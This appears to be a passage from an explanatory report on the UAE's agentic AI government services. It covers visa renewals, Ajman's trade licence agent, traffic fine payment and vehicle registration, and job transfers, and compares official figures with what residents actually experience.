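Varghese wrote that visa renewals "could move from days to minutes" because the system would handle checks and approvals instantly. GDRFA Dubai's part of the process already seems to be that fast. Al Bayan reported that the directorate's analysis of its automated transactions found the time for a single procedure had fallen from 48 hours to 10 seconds. The directorate's page for private-sector employees also gives a completion time of 48 hours. The directorate also reports 70% fewer visits to its service centres, which it attributes to its digital services in general.

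The figures for a whole renewal vary, and all of them come from the directorate or its officials. In 2025, one report gave two minutes for the platform, and Al Falasi said 10 to 20 seconds. In December 2026 the figure was one minute, and Al Mansouri gave one to five minutes for the approval of simple applications. The shortest figures probably cover only the computer's processing, while the longer ones include the customer's part. Ali (2026), in *Dubai residents can renew visas in one minute via WhatsApp*, wrote that Salama was "designed to complete" a renewal in a minute, which describes an aim. A week later, the process was described as taking as little as a minute, depending on how quickly the customer replied. Anyone who has to find a passport, photograph it and type in an address will need longer. The count of 147 transactions did not include times.

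More importantly, the minute starts only once everything else is ready. Virtuzone's *UAE Residence Visa Renewal in 2026*, a guide from a firm that sets up businesses, says that Salama speeds up the digital part, while medical screening, sponsorship checks, compliance with work permit rules and the Emirates ID remain separate steps. Suppose the accountant's husband has his blood test and X-ray on a Monday. The result arrives on Tuesday or Wednesday, she renews his visa on WhatsApp in a few minutes, and he then waits for the ICP to produce his card and a courier to deliver it. That wait matters because the ICP has approved the card as the replacement for the visa sticker in the passport. Under the old 48-hour standard, the visa might have come through on Friday, so Salama has saved the couple up to two days and perhaps a trip to a service centre, although the whole renewal still takes days.

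Larger time savings would have to come from the other steps. If an agent booked the medical test as soon as the window opened and sent the Emirates ID application to the ICP once the visa came through, the couple would lose less time between steps. For many families, those gaps are probably longer than the official processing. Shortening them requires GDRFA Dubai, the ICP and the medical centres to coordinate each renewal. Mira might eventually make that possible, but officials have not yet explained how it will connect with GDRFA Dubai.

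### Who approves the visa?

Deciding an application, unlike preparing it, uses the authority's legal power to grant or refuse the visa. An agent can check the accountant's eligibility before applying to predict the outcome for her employer, but when the authority runs the same check on the application, it is deciding whether she can stay. A mistake in preparation usually causes delay, and an official can still catch it, but a mistaken refusal may force a person to stop working or leave the country.

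Software already approves some visas in Dubai. Al Mansouri said that simple applications can be "approved automatically" within one to five minutes, which leaves little time for an official to read the file. Cases involving age conditions or complicated family relationships may need extra checks. He did not explain whether people or software do those checks.

A simple program can approve a renewal automatically without an AI system weighing up the case. For example, GDRFA Dubai automatically approves certain renewals for parents and parents-in-law if the sponsor has met the financial deposit and the medical test raises no restriction, according to its *Renewal of a residence permit for humanitarian cases*. Salama may work in a similar way, with AI conducting the conversation and fixed rules granting the visa. That would be the safer design, because a fixed rule gives the same answer to everyone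 with the same facts and an official can check afterwards whether the program applied it correctly. GDRFA Dubai has reported that 97% of its services used AI in 2025, but that figure covers any use of AI, so it does not show how many services let AI make decisions.

No official appears to have said that an AI agent may refuse a visa, in Dubai or elsewhere in the UAE. An authority could sensibly let software approve the clear cases and send every possible refusal to a person. Al Mansouri's description of extra checks is compatible with that arrangement, but it would also be compatible with a second program that refuses applications.

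Federal officials have not gone as far as Al Mansouri, and none appears to have said that an agent may approve a residence visa. The ICP could adopt automatic approval for simple renewals, as Dubai has, or keep an official in charge of every case and use agents only to prepare the file. Until it announces which, it is safer for anyone renewing through Mira to wait for the renewed permit, because a message that the application has gone through may mean only that the ICP has received it.

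## Renewing a trade licence

Trade licences fall outside the federal plan because the emirates and free zones issue them. The first transaction that any UAE government announced as carried out by agentic AI was a trade licence renewal in Ajman in July 2026. Ajman's announcement shows more about how an agent handles an official transaction than the federal statements do, but it omits several details that a business owner would want.

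### What a renewal normally involves

A trade licence allows a person or company to carry out one or more specific economic activities, according to the Ajman Department of Economic Development's *Commercial Licenses Issuance Service*. Anyone who runs a business needs one, whatever its size, but employees don't.

According to the Government of Ajman's *Renew Trade License*, an applicant logs in with UAE Pass, submits the application and documents, pays, and receives a licence valid for one to three more years. The most important document is a valid lease for the premises, which the Municipality and Planning Department must attest. A branch can renew only after the main business has renewed, and some activities, such as those the emirate classes as high-risk, also need approval from another authority.

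The listed fees add up to AED 2,810 (about $765), more than half of which is an AED 1,500 contribution to a national social responsibility fund. The chamber of commerce charges another AED 1,000 to 5,000. Ajman Department of Economic Development's *Commercial License Renewal Service* has different figures for some of the same items. It lists AED 200 for the unified register of economic activities, compared with AED 10 on the government's main website, and adds AED 3,000 for limited liability companies. A clerk would know which list is current, but an AI agent that quotes or collects the fees would get the wrong total from one of these two official pages.

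The two pages also give different renewal times, 15 minutes and 10 minutes. Both times must be for a tailor who has everything ready. If his lease has run out, he first has to agree a new one with the landlord and get the municipality to attest it, which could easily take longer than the renewal. The economic department allows him a month after the licence expires before it charges for late renewal.

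### How the Ajman agent works

Ajman announced the renewal on 23 July. Its digital department built the system, and the economic department remains responsible for the licence. Aletihad's *Ajman becomes first government in UAE to launch headless government services* (2026) and a longer Arabic version in Al Bayan carry the official statement. The statement describes the service in general terms and does not name the business that used it.

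The tailor would first get an automatic notification before his licence expires. Ajman has not announced how many days' notice owners get. A link in the notification opens an assistant in AjmanOne, the emirate's app for all its services. By then the system has worked out which steps his renewal needs. It asks for his approval and then coordinates those steps with the departments involved.

If the lease is still valid, the renewal can go ahead. If the lease also has to be renewed, the assistant takes the tailor to the municipality's lease renewal and then resumes the licence renewal. An ordinary online form would probably have rejected his application or left him to work out what was wrong. Handling the lease is the most useful part of the service, because many owners probably discover the problem only when they try to renew the licence.

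It is also the part that looks most like agentic AI, since the next step depends on what the system finds, but a conventional program could also follow the rule "if the lease has expired, open the lease renewal". Ajman has not explained which parts rely on AI and which on fixed rules, so it is hard to tell how much the agent plans for itself, though this matters little to the tailor as long as the correct licence arrives.

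The statement does not describe how the owner pays or how the department issues the renewed licence at the end of the process.

### What "headless" means

Ajman calls this a "headless" service. In software, the "head" is the part people see, such as a website or an app screen, and a headless system keeps the underlying work separate from it. The Arabic term in Al Bayan's version means "without an interface". Ajman's digital department said it can offer such a service through any present or future digital channel without rebuilding it for each one.

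The tailor still sees an interface, the assistant in AjmanOne, but the renewal is no longer tied to one set of web pages. The same renewal could later run through a phone call or another government's assistant, if Ajman allowed it.

On 7 December 2026, Ajman launched Amna, an assistant that uses agentic AI to submit service requests on people's behalf. Al Bayan reported that Amna would appear in AjmanOne's chat section within days and later take spoken requests through the government's call centre. The first phase includes 14 services from the Municipality and Planning Department. Renewing a commercial lease may be one of them, since that department handles leases, but the launch report does not list the 14 services or describe how Amna relates to the assistant announced in July.

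### Guided or fully automated?

News reports differ on how much the owner has to do. The National's *Ajman uses agentic AI to renew trade licence in UAE government first* (2026) called the transaction "fully automated". Fast Company Middle East's *Ajman becomes the first UAE government to deploy agentic AI* described a move to "autonomous execution", in which the system renews licences before businesses apply. Middle East AI News' *Ajman launches trade licence renewal AI agent* said under the headline that licences are "renewed automatically", but said in the text that customers are "guided through renewal".

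The official statement supports the guided version. It uses "automatically" to describe the notification and how the licence renewal resumes after the lease, but not the whole transaction. The National explained a headless service as "fully automated", which seems to be a misunderstanding, because a headless service can still need a person's agreement at every stage. In its own account, customers go to the assistant to complete the renewal.

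Fast Company makes a smaller error in writing that the AI "secures approvals", which sounds as if the system gets permission from government departments by itself. In the official English version, the system "requests approval". In the Arabic version, it does this before coordinating with the departments, so the approval is almost certainly the owner's. A sentence found only in the Arabic version states that the customer remains the decision-maker at every main step.

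Putting the statement together with the ordinary requirements gives a fairly clear idea of what is left for the tailor:

| Task | Does the owner still do it? |
|---|---|
| Remember the expiry date | No, the system sends a notification |
| Open the assistant | Yes, through the link |
| Work out the steps and the departments | No |
| Approve the renewal | Yes |
| Renew an expired lease | Yes, with guidance |
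| Get approvals for a high-risk activity | Unclear |
| Pay | Probably, as the fees still apply |
| Sign | Unclear; the ordinary service requires a UAE Pass login |

As with a visa, the tailor's approval matters because he may not want to renew, and a renewal costs him at least AED 3,810, including the chamber's fee. The lease also needs the landlord's agreement. An agent can prepare a new contract, but the landlord may want a higher rent or a different tenant.

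It is less clear how much work officials will still do. Middle East AI News wrote that the system needs "minimal human input on either side", which would mean that officials also do little. Ajman itself promised only human oversight where required, without explaining when that would be. For a simple renewal, the department mostly has to check facts, such as whether the lease is valid and the fees have been paid, and software can do this reliably if the records are accurate.

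### How many licences since July?

Ajman does not appear to have published usage figures for the service. The July announcement covered one completed transaction and the launch of the service for others to use. At an AI exhibition in Abu Dhabi in October, Ajman's economic department showed the licence renewal and its municipality showed the renewal of commercial leases, but Al Bayan's report gave no usage figures. Later that month, Emirates 24|7's *UAE harnesses AI to deliver proactive, autonomous government services* (2026) cited "Ajman's licence renewals" alongside agents in Abu Dhabi and Dubai as evidence that AI was starting to perform tasks, but its summary gave no count either.

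The economic department's page shows 10,247 users for licence renewal, but it does not state the period or separate renewals through the agent from those through the website or a service centre. The agent might have handled anywhere from a handful to thousands of renewals by December.

No failures have been published, which is weak evidence that there were none. Ajman has not released figures such as the share of owners who started with the assistant but had to finish elsewhere, or the number of renewals that stalled because the municipality's lease record was out of date.

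Ajman has not given a time for a renewal through the agent. The nearest comparison is an agent that the emirate's chamber of commerce launched in October for certificates of origin, which show where exported goods were made. Emarat Al Youm reported that it completes an application in under three minutes, with four clicks from the applicant. If the licence agent were equally fast, it would save the tailor about 12 minutes on the official 15-minute renewal, at most once a year. Timely notice of an expired lease would help him far more.

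### Why a new licence is harder

Varghese suggested that a business owner applying for a licence "could receive approval within minutes", with automatic document checks and payment. Karan Gupta, a senior partner at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, similarly predicted in an article on the website of WebEngage, a software company, that an agent could handle a trade licence in a single session, at any hour. Ajman's service may already do this for an owner with a valid lease. But Varghese's examples, an application and a business registration, seem to be about new licences, which require much more than renewals.

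| | Renewal in Ajman | New licence in Ajman |
|---|---|---|
| Trade name | Already in place | The owner has to reserve one |
| Foreign owner | No separate approval listed | The ICP has to approve |
| High-risk activity | Other authorities approve if necessary | Other authorities approve |
| Lease | The municipality attests it | The municipality attests it |
| Company papers | No new memorandum among the steps | Memorandum of association |
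| Length of licence | One to three years | One year |
| Official time | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Users shown | 10,247 | 236 |

The economic department gives the same 10 minutes for both, but a new company's founders have to go through up to seven steps and deal with several authorities, so the figure can't cover the whole process. On paper, Ajman was already issuing licences "within minutes" without an agent. The days or weeks that founders actually spend go mostly on the steps before those 10 minutes begin. An agent would have to shorten those steps for Varghese's forecast to be true in practice.

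Some of the extra steps only involve applying a rule. For example, the partners' nationalities determine whether certain professional partnerships need a local service agent, who must be a UAE citizen. A program with the partners' passports can apply that rule, probably more consistently than a tired clerk. The Government of Ajman's *Issue Trade License* already calls for copies of those passports and identity cards.

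Other steps require someone to make a decision for the first time. If the founder wants to store chemicals, an authority has to decide whether the activity and the premises are safe. The ICP has to decide whether to approve a foreign owner. At renewal, the authorities have generally made these decisions already and mainly need to check whether anything has changed. An agent that wrongly renews a licence usually extends a permission that an official once considered, whereas an agent that wrongly approves a new business may let it start operating before any official has looked at it.

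Varghese also suggested that companies' compliance requirements, including renewals, could be managed automatically from existing data. Ajman's service supports this more modest forecast much better, although Ajman still asks the owner first.

At the October exhibition, Ajman's free-zone authority showed OneClick, a system for setting up businesses and issuing instant licences. Al Bayan described it in a single phrase, so it is unclear what OneClick checks or which businesses qualify. An authority can issue instant licences safely if it decides beforehand which low-risk activities need no individual review, and OneClick may work this way.

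### Businesses and the federal plan

Ajman's licence service does not count towards the federal target of 50%. The emirate built it for its own licences, in its own app, about three months after the federal Cabinet announced its plan. Ajman described the launch as in line with the national direction, and the vice-chairman of its chamber of commerce linked the certificate of origin to the federal target. The chamber and the economic department both belong to Ajman, so these remarks do not report progress on the federal plan.

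The case shows that an agent can handle a real transaction across two departments, but those departments answer to the same small government and share an app. Mira has to connect dozens of federal entities, and to renew the tailor's licence it would also need Ajman's agreement and a link to Ajman's systems. Ajman's agent does not help a tailor in neighbouring Sharjah, who has to wait for Sharjah to build or adopt one.

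The nearest federal equivalent is a package of 13 government services for industrial investors, which visitors could try at Mira Lab in December. Al Bayan reports that the Ministry of Industry and Advanced Technology presented it. The package fits Sheikh Mohammed's promise in May to offer bundles for businesses and investors, which Dubai Media Office recorded.

The 13-service package is meant for people who invest in industry, such as someone opening a factory, so most shopkeepers will never use it. Neither Al Bayan nor Ata lists the services, so it is unclear whether they include any licence or only related tasks such as registrations and certificates. If the package leaves out the documents that the emirate has to issue, investors will still have to get a trade licence and an attested lease separately. Ajman's agent already combines these two.

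Investors may also have to wait longer than other users. Bin Taliah did not name business services among the areas for Mira's opening in March 2027, so the package might not arrive until the general deadline at the end of 2027.

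## Traffic fines, late-renewal fines and driving licences

Payment is the only part of the traffic fine process that the federal plan covers so far. It was also the only traffic service on Ata's list from Mira Lab in December. The plan does not cover using cameras to accuse drivers or software to rule on their objections. The table separates the four acts involved.

| Act | Who does it now | Have officials included it in the plan? |
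|---|---|---|
| Detecting the offence | Police officers and roadside cameras | No |
| Issuing the fine | The emirate's police or transport authority | No |
| Paying the fine | The driver, through an app, website or service centre | Yes |
| Contesting the fine | The driver objects and the authority decides | No |

No official appears to have proposed letting an AI agent issue traffic fines, set their amounts or decide objections to them. Such a proposal would probably come from the emirates' police and transport authorities, which do not have to meet the federal target.

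Machines already detect many traffic offences. Roadside radars have measured cars' speed and read their number plates since long before agentic AI. Dubai's Roads and Transport Authority (RTA) has also launched a system to monitor whether delivery motorcycles comply with the rules, according to RTA's *Press Releases*. Neither is part of the federal plan, but an agent that pays fines has to rely on what the camera recorded, so if a radar misreads a plate, faster payment means the wrong person pays sooner.

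### How drivers find, pay and dispute fines now

A driver caught speeding gets a text message. Anyone who wants to check sooner can use the Interior Ministry's website or app, or the website of the police in the emirate concerned. According to Emirates 24|7's *UAE traffic fines guide*, a driver using Dubai Police's app signs in with UAE Pass, opens the fines service and enters the plate's number, code and place of issue. Paying requires no paper documents. Because the process is already short, an agent that only paid fines would save most drivers just a few minutes.

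Drivers must pay all their traffic fines before they can renew a driving licence or a vehicle ownership card, according to u.ae's official guidance, *traffic fines*. Someone who ignored a text message about a fine in February may find in November that they can't renew their car's registration until they pay.

Driving with an expired registration risks another fine. Dubai Police had issued nearly 50,000 fines for expired registration in 2026 by the start of November, or about 160 a day, according to The National's *Dubai Police issue nearly 50,000 fines to drivers with expired registration* (2026). Some of those owners must have forgotten the renewal date, and an agent that tracked it would have helped them. It would have done little for owners who could not afford their earlier fines or whose cars would have failed the safety check.

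How drivers dispute a fine depends on the emirate. Dubai's RTA added an online service to its website in 2025 for contesting violations, according to Dubai Media Office's *AED 5.3 billion in Revenue Generated Through RTA's Digital Channels in 2025*. In Abu Dhabi, drivers submit a grievance through the TAMM platform. *Road rules rewind*, a guide from the property website Bayut, advises them to check the photograph of the number plate first, because they have to prove that the fine is wrong.

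Sharjah Police take objections over WhatsApp and through the Interior Ministry's app, according to Shory, an insurance platform. It says objections there tend to succeed when the radar caught the wrong lane, the plate was misread, the driver had already sold the car or there was a real emergency. Shory also warns drivers to object before they pay, because paying counts as accepting the fine. This is a company's advice about one emirate, not an official national rule, but it is a good reason to be careful with any agent that pays fines automatically. A driver could lose the chance to object before hearing of the offence.

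### One request, from the fine to the renewal

Suppose a teacher in Abu Dhabi makes a single request, like the one Varghese imagined, for an agent to renew her car's registration, which expires in two weeks. She has forgotten an AED 600 speeding fine from 50 days ago. No authority has published exactly how an agent would handle her case, but the current rules determine most of what it would have to do.

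The agent has to find the fine, which could be on the car's record or her driving licence and could come from any emirate where she has driven. It should then show her the date, place and photograph, and ask whether she accepts the fine. This is the point to stop if she had lent the car to somebody or the plate in the photograph is not hers.

Abu Dhabi takes 35% off a fine paid within 60 days and 25% off one paid later but within a year, according to Gulf News' *Abu Dhabi offers exclusive traffic discounts through government app*. Serious offences do not qualify for the larger discount. The teacher would pay AED 390 today, but AED 450 if the agent waited another eleven days. Aletihad (2025) reported that about 1.4 million motorists benefited from the scheme in 2024. An agent that overlooked it could therefore cost people in the emirate a lot of money.

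Choosing when to pay is harder elsewhere because most emirates announce discounts of up to 50% for limited periods around major national occasions. An agent that paid every fine immediately would usually miss these discounts, while one that waited for them might leave the driver unable to renew. The agent can't know about a discount before the police announce it, so it would have to explain the choice and let the driver make it.

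The choice of app may also affect how much a driver pays. Abu Dhabi Police said the discounts would appear only in the TAMM app. If this still applies when Mira opens in March, a driver who pays an Abu Dhabi fine through Mira could be charged the full amount, unless the emirate and the federal government arrange to share the discount. The police also offer interest-free instalments through several banks, according to Gulf News' *Abu Dhabi Police offers up to 35 per cent discount*. Drivers who need instalments would lose that option if an agent just charged the card on file.

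The teacher then has to decide whether to consent to renewing the registration and whether to consent to paying the fine. She may want to renew but contest the fine, in which case the unpaid fine would hold up the renewal. She would also need to know whether an objection stops the 60-day clock. A single "pay and renew" button would not show her any of this, although it would be adequate for most people, who know they were speeding and want to settle the matter quickly.

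Once she agrees, the agent pays the fine and waits until the police record shows that she owes nothing, because it can't apply for the renewal before then. The car also needs valid insurance and may need an inspection. If it fails the inspection after the agent has paid, she will have paid AED 390 and still have no registration. She owed the money anyway, but a well-designed agent would check for obstacles like this before asking her to pay.

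### Mahboub and Dubai's other assistants

RTA has come closest to building this sequence. In October 2026 it announced an agentic version of Mahboub, its virtual assistant. Emarat Al Youm reports that the new version uses specialised agents suited to the customer's request, for example to pay a vehicle's fines and then renew its registration. The customer confirms their identity with UAE Pass and pays through Dubai Sadad, a payment platform, within the same conversation. The first services also include issuing clearance certificates and renewing plate number reservations. Mahboub works in Arabic and English.

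RTA was still preparing to open the new version of Mahboub to the public in 2026, and it does not appear to have announced a date. The full headline of Emirates 24|7's *RTA upgrades Mahboub with Agentic AI* (2026) makes it sound as if the service is already available: "Pay fines and renew registration in Dubai in one conversation".

Mahboub already handles fine payments and vehicle renewals, so the upgrade mainly adds the connection between them. It had held more than 27 million conversations and completed 800,000 transactions since October 2018, according to RTA's *Revamping Services and Initiatives Through the Virtual Assistant (mahboub)* (2025). That is about three transactions for every 100 conversations, which suggests that most customers wanted information. The 800,000 transactions are also few compared with the 628 million that RTA recorded across its digital channels in 2025 alone.

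Other figures for Mahboub are harder to interpret. In August 2025, RTA put the number of services at 330, but its full-year results give 32 "interactive" services, perhaps because the rest only answer questions. RTA also reported that Mahboub passes 1.5% of chats to staff and took this as evidence of its accuracy, but the figure would also be low if frustrated customers gave up. When the new version opens, the share of people who finish a combined payment and renewal after starting one would be much more informative.

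People in Dubai can also ask about fines through Dubai AI, the city's general assistant. In December, the emirate's main services app, DubaiNow, connected some of its 450 or more services to the assistant, including traffic fine checks and Emirates ID renewal, according to Al Bayan's *«دبي الآن» يتيح طلب خدماته الحكومية بالصوت والكتابة عبر «Dubai AI»* (2026). A customer can type or say "renew my vehicle" in Arabic or English, and the assistant leads them to the service, where they review their details and pay if the service allows it. Harib Al Ali, a product executive at DubaiNow, said the connection saves people from searching the app's menus for a service. The customer still has to complete the transaction, so for now Dubai AI mostly directs people to services rather than acting as an agent.

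Dubai has a more ambitious plan, the City AI Agent, which Sheikh Hamdan bin Mohammed, the crown prince, approved on 18 November 2026. Its agents are meant to understand what people need, carry out tasks and coordinate procedures across the emirate's government entities. *Dubai launches "City AI Agent" to understand residents' needs and revolutionise services* (Saseendran, 2026) gives no opening date or list of transactions. Such an agent could in principle find a police fine, pay it and renew the vehicle registration with RTA, but Dubai has not promised this service.

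Sheikh Hamdan launched 93 other agents on the same day, which work inside the government on human resources, finance and procurement. Dubai expects them to carry out more than 34 million tasks a year across 85 entities, saving over 812,000 working hours and more than AED 151 million. That is about 86 seconds of staff time saved per task, so most of the tasks must be very small. Residents will notice the savings only if the government spends the freed hours on services.

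### The driving licence itself

Officials have been less specific about renewing driving licences than about renewing car registrations. Licence renewal was not on the Mira Lab list, and the services named for the new Mahboub concern vehicles. Before renewing a licence, a driver must clear any fines and, in Dubai, pass an eye test. An agent could book the test and forward the result, but the driver would still have to take the test.

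RTA is trying to make that step easier. At GITEX in December, it presented a Smart Licensing System with a medical booth, a mobile vehicle inspection and an eye test on a phone (Khalil, 2026, *Dubai RTA unveils AI-powered smart licensing services*). RTA wants to reduce visits to testing centres, but the phone test is still a pilot. If it works, it could save a driver more time than an agent that fills in the form, because going to an optician takes longer than completing the form on an app. RTA would also need to verify that the person taking the test is the driver.

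The published figures do not show how many people could benefit. RTA issued 119,188 driving licences in the first half of 2026, of which 96,400 were new and 22,788 replaced licences from countries that have an exchange arrangement with the UAE. Renewals would add to this total.

### What a missed date costs

A driver who pays a traffic fine late may lose a discount, while a resident who misses a visa or identity card deadline can owe a fine that grows every day. In 2022 the UAE replaced overstay fines that varied by visa type with a uniform fine of AED 50 a day. The standard fine for renewing an Emirates ID late is AED 20 a day, up to AED 1,000, starting 30 days after the card expires. The government can change or waive these amounts, so anyone who owes a fine should confirm the figure with the ICP, or with the GDRFA in Dubai, before paying.

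The overstay fine also has a grace period of 30 days to six months, depending on the type of visa. That makes a big difference to the bill. Suppose the accountant in Dubai forgets to renew her husband's visa, which expires on the same day as his Emirates ID. The table shows what the couple would owe if they renewed both documents 45 or 90 days after expiry.

| | 45 days late | 90 days late |
|---|---|---|
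| Overstay fine, with 30 days' grace | AED 750 | AED 3,000 |
| Overstay fine, with 60 days' grace | None | AED 1,500 |
| Emirates ID fine | AED 300 | AED 1,000 (the maximum) |
| **Total with 30 days' grace** | **AED 1,050** | **AED 4,000** |
| **Total with 60 days' grace** | **AED 300** | **AED 2,500** |

With the shorter grace period, a delay of a month and a half costs more than the AED 740 in charges that GDRFA Dubai lists for renewing an employee's visa. The couple would still have to pay for the renewal.

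Ata's list of services at Mira Lab does not include paying overstay fines. Mira could do more good by preventing them with a timely message, since a family that renews within the grace period owes nothing. This is one of the clearest ways the plan could save residents money without changing the fines.

### AutoGov, and who pays if an agent forgets

In October 2025, Abu Dhabi added a function called AutoGov to TAMM, which brings together more than 1,100 public and private services. AutoGov automatically manages recurring tasks such as renewing licences, paying utility bills and scheduling routine health appointments, so users don't have to remember the dates. They can set preferences and customise what it automates, according to the Department of Government Enablement (2025), which announced the function.

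AutoGov is optional. Ruba Al Hassan, a director general at the same department, described how it handles a car registration: "I enter my preferences, give my consent, and then I forget about it." *Abu Dhabi Invests $3.5 Billion in AI-Powered Government to Automate Public Services* (Rashid, 2026) describes AutoGov as part of an AED 13 billion programme to transform the emirate's digital services by 2027. The emirate does not appear to have published how much of that money is for AutoGov.

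Standing consent suits car registration, which nearly every owner wants to renew, much better than it suits traffic fines. Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *Abu Dhabi's AI-native government runs daily life* that TAMM pays parking fines, "sometimes before you ask", drawing on Axios' interviews with TAMM's director general. The official launch statement mentions licence renewals and utility payments but not fines. However, a driver cannot renew a registration with fines outstanding, so AutoGov must either pay them or stop and ask the driver. Anyone who might want to contest a fine has reason to find out which it does before switching it on.

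It is also hard to tell how well AutoGov works, because Abu Dhabi does not appear to have published how many people use it or how many renewals it has completed or missed. Mohamed Al Askar, TAMM's director general, told Aletihad that TAMM eliminates 34 million visits to service centres and 5.5 million hours of government work each year. But he gave those figures as AutoGov was launching, before it could have affected them.

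Al Hassan promises that people can stop thinking about the renewal date. However, no official appears to have explained who would owe the money if AutoGov failed to renew a registration and the police then fined the driver. The owner is normally responsible for keeping a car registered, so the fine would most likely go to the owner, who would then have to persuade the authorities to cancel it.

That seems fair in some cases, such as when the agent cannot renew because the owner's bank card has expired, or because the car needs an inspection and the owner has ignored three messages about it. It seems quite unfair if AutoGov accepted the instruction and had everything it needed but did nothing because of a fault. The driver would then be paying one part of the government for another part's mistake. Many cases would fall in between, such as when AutoGov sent a warning to an old phone number.

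Visas can also involve an employer. If an agent used by the accountant's employer missed her renewal date, the overstay fine would build up on her record even though she could not have renewed the visa herself. She and the company would have to settle who pays, and the company might blame the government's system. A clear record of what each of them asked the agent to do, and what it reported back, would help a great deal.

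The authorities could prevent much of this by waiving the late fine when an official agent confirms that it will renew a document and then misses the date through its own fault. No UAE authority appears to have adopted such a rule. Until one does, people who use AutoGov or a similar service should set their own reminder of the date and save the agent's confirmation message.

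## Changing jobs and certifying documents

A resident who changes employer needs a new work permit, contract and residence visa and an updated Emirates ID, and the old employer has to cancel the old papers. Varghese's idea of handling all this without separate applications is attractive because each application depends on the one before it. But it is difficult because both companies and the worker each have to agree to part of the move, and the company losing the worker may be slow to act.

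### The present sequence

Suppose a marketing manager in Sharjah is leaving one private company for another. Neither company is in a free zone, so the Ministry of Human Resources and Emiratisation (MOHRE) issues their employees' work permits and the ICP issues the visas.

| Step | Authority | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Ending the old job | None, unless there is a dispute | Whoever ends the contract gives written notice |
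| Cancelling the old permit and contract | MOHRE | The old employer applies and the employee signs |
| Cancelling the old visa | ICP | The old employer |
| Job offer | MOHRE provides the form | The new employer and the employee sign |
| New work permit | MOHRE | The new employer applies and pays |
| New contract | MOHRE | The new employer and the employee sign |
| Medical test | Health authority | The employee attends |
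| New visa and Emirates ID | ICP | The new employer applies; the employee gives fingerprints if necessary |

The notice period is one to three months, according to the UAE Government's *Terminating employment contracts and arbitrary dismissal*, though the two sides can agree to shorten it. A worker on probation must give a month's notice before joining another company in the country. The new employer must then compensate the old one for its recruitment costs unless the worker and the old employer agree otherwise, as Tabrez (2026) explains in *Leaving your job in the UAE*.

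To cancel the permit, the old employer must pay any fines for late permits and declare that it has paid the manager everything it owes her. MOHRE's *Cancellation of Work Permits and Employment Contracts* also requires her to sign that she agrees to the cancellation and has received the money. The ministry takes two working days to process the cancellation.

The new employer then applies for a transfer permit. MOHRE's *Administrative Resolution No.38 of 2022* (2022) requires an offer on the ministry's form signed by both parties, a job that fits the company's line of business, and a valid company licence. Only the company's authorised signatory can apply. The application also takes two working days, and federal fees range from AED 300 to AED 3,500, depending on the company's category. The ICP grants the visa on the basis of the work permit, so a delay at the ministry also delays the visa and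 any later steps.

The manager doesn't have to leave the country. The Law Reporters' *UAE Clarifies Job-switch Rules* puts the whole transfer at two to four weeks, not counting the notice period.

After cancellation, the new employer has 90 days to apply for the permit, but the manager has to get a new visa or leave before her grace period ends. If that period is 30 days, she could be paying overstay fines two months before the permit deadline. She can't get the new permit before cancelling the old one, because she must not have an active permit when the new employer applies, according to an October 2026 report on the news site Akhbrna. The safest order is therefore to sign the new offer, cancel the old permit and apply for the new one immediately. An AI agent could keep these steps in order better than two personnel departments that aren't in contact.

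### The Work Bundle

The government had already joined up much of this before it announced the agentic AI plan. The Work Bundle, a platform for private-sector employers, opened in Dubai in March 2024 and in the other emirates that June. It connects MOHRE, the ICP and the health authorities, so that a company fills in one form and makes one payment. MOHRE's *Work Bundle expands to cover all emirates* (2024) gives these savings:

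| | Before | With the Work Bundle |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms | 5 | 1 |
| Services | 8 | 1 |
| Steps | 15 | 5 |
| Documents | 16 | 5 |
| Visits to service centres | 7 | 2 |
| Working days | 30 | 5 |

The ministry published these figures on the day of the national launch, so for most of the country they were forecasts. The same is true of its national totals. Rasheed, in *Hiring in UAE*, later gave these as annual savings of 25 million steps, 12.5 million visits and 62.5 million working days. Each total is exactly 2.5 million times the saving per transaction in the table, so the ministry seems to have assumed 2.5 million transactions a year, each achieving the full saving.

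Rasheed also reported reductions of 72% in procedures, 79% in documents, 77% in visits and 83% in time. The 83% matches the fall from 30 days to five, while the other reductions are slightly larger than the table implies. They may reflect later improvements, but the ministry did not explain how it measured them. Five working days is well below The Law Reporters' two to four weeks, possibly in part because a job change includes a cancellation as well as a hire.

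The bundle offers three main services: hiring an employee, renewing a permit and cancelling one. MOHRE does not list changing jobs as a service. The manager's old employer has to request a cancellation, and her new employer has to make a separate hiring request. That hiring request already covers the permit, contract, medical test, visa and Emirates ID, so most of what Varghese forecast was in place for the new employer two years before his forecast.

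### What an agent would add

An agent would save little time on MOHRE's checks, because software already does most of them. *UAE labour market* (Rasheed, 2026) describes an AI system that checks passports, contracts, photographs and other permit data. MOHRE says the system has processed more than 11 million transactions and cut the review of each from about 10 minutes to less than one. It also reported that automation and AI completed about 13 million transactions "without human intervention" between January and 10 December 2025. This goes further than anything the ICP has announced about visas. But Rasheed does not break down the 13 million, so they could include many routine renewals and few decisions that anyone would dispute.

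In June 2026 the ministry also announced that it had eliminated all supporting documents for work permits and removed 75% to 97% of the data fields for some permits, according to Rasheed's *New MoHRE update reshapes UAE work permit*. Yet the service guide that Akhbrna summarised in October still required a photograph, a passport copy and the signed offer for a transfer. Rasheed's *UAE cuts paperwork for 13 types of work permits* repeated the announcement in November, but it also invited comments until 30 July, so it probably reused the June text. The announcement and the guide could both be accurate if the ministry now takes the photograph and passport from its records, though it can't get the offer that way until both sides have signed it.

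Most of the remaining delay comes from people waiting for one another. An agent could watch for the cancellation, submit the permit application the same day, book the medical test and warn the manager if her grace period was running short. If she sponsors her children, it could also work out how the change affects their visas, which may be what Varghese meant by "related services". Mira's planned functions, as Saseendran reported them, would cover most of these tasks.

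But officials have not promised this for job changes. At Mira Lab, MOHRE showed a service for issuing and renewing employment contracts. Al Bayan and Ata don't mention transferring or cancelling permits. According to Rasheed's *Quitting your UAE job*, the ministry already uses an AI system to issue and renew contracts automatically, and was collecting customers' opinions on it in July. The contracts service may build on that system.

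### Three parties and their consent

An agent acting only for the manager could send her notice, estimate what her old employer owes her and book her medical test. Her old employer has to apply to cancel her permit, and the new company's authorised signatory has to request the new one, so the agent could do neither. If she told Mira "I'm changing jobs", it would still have to wait for both companies.

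The new employer's agent could prepare the offer, the permit application and the visa file. It could not make the old employer declare that it had paid her. The agent would need to check whether her old permit is still active, but that should not give it access to her old salary or any dispute about it. The old employer's agent could complete the cancellation form but would normally need her signature. The ministry makes exceptions, including for workers who have died or are abroad.

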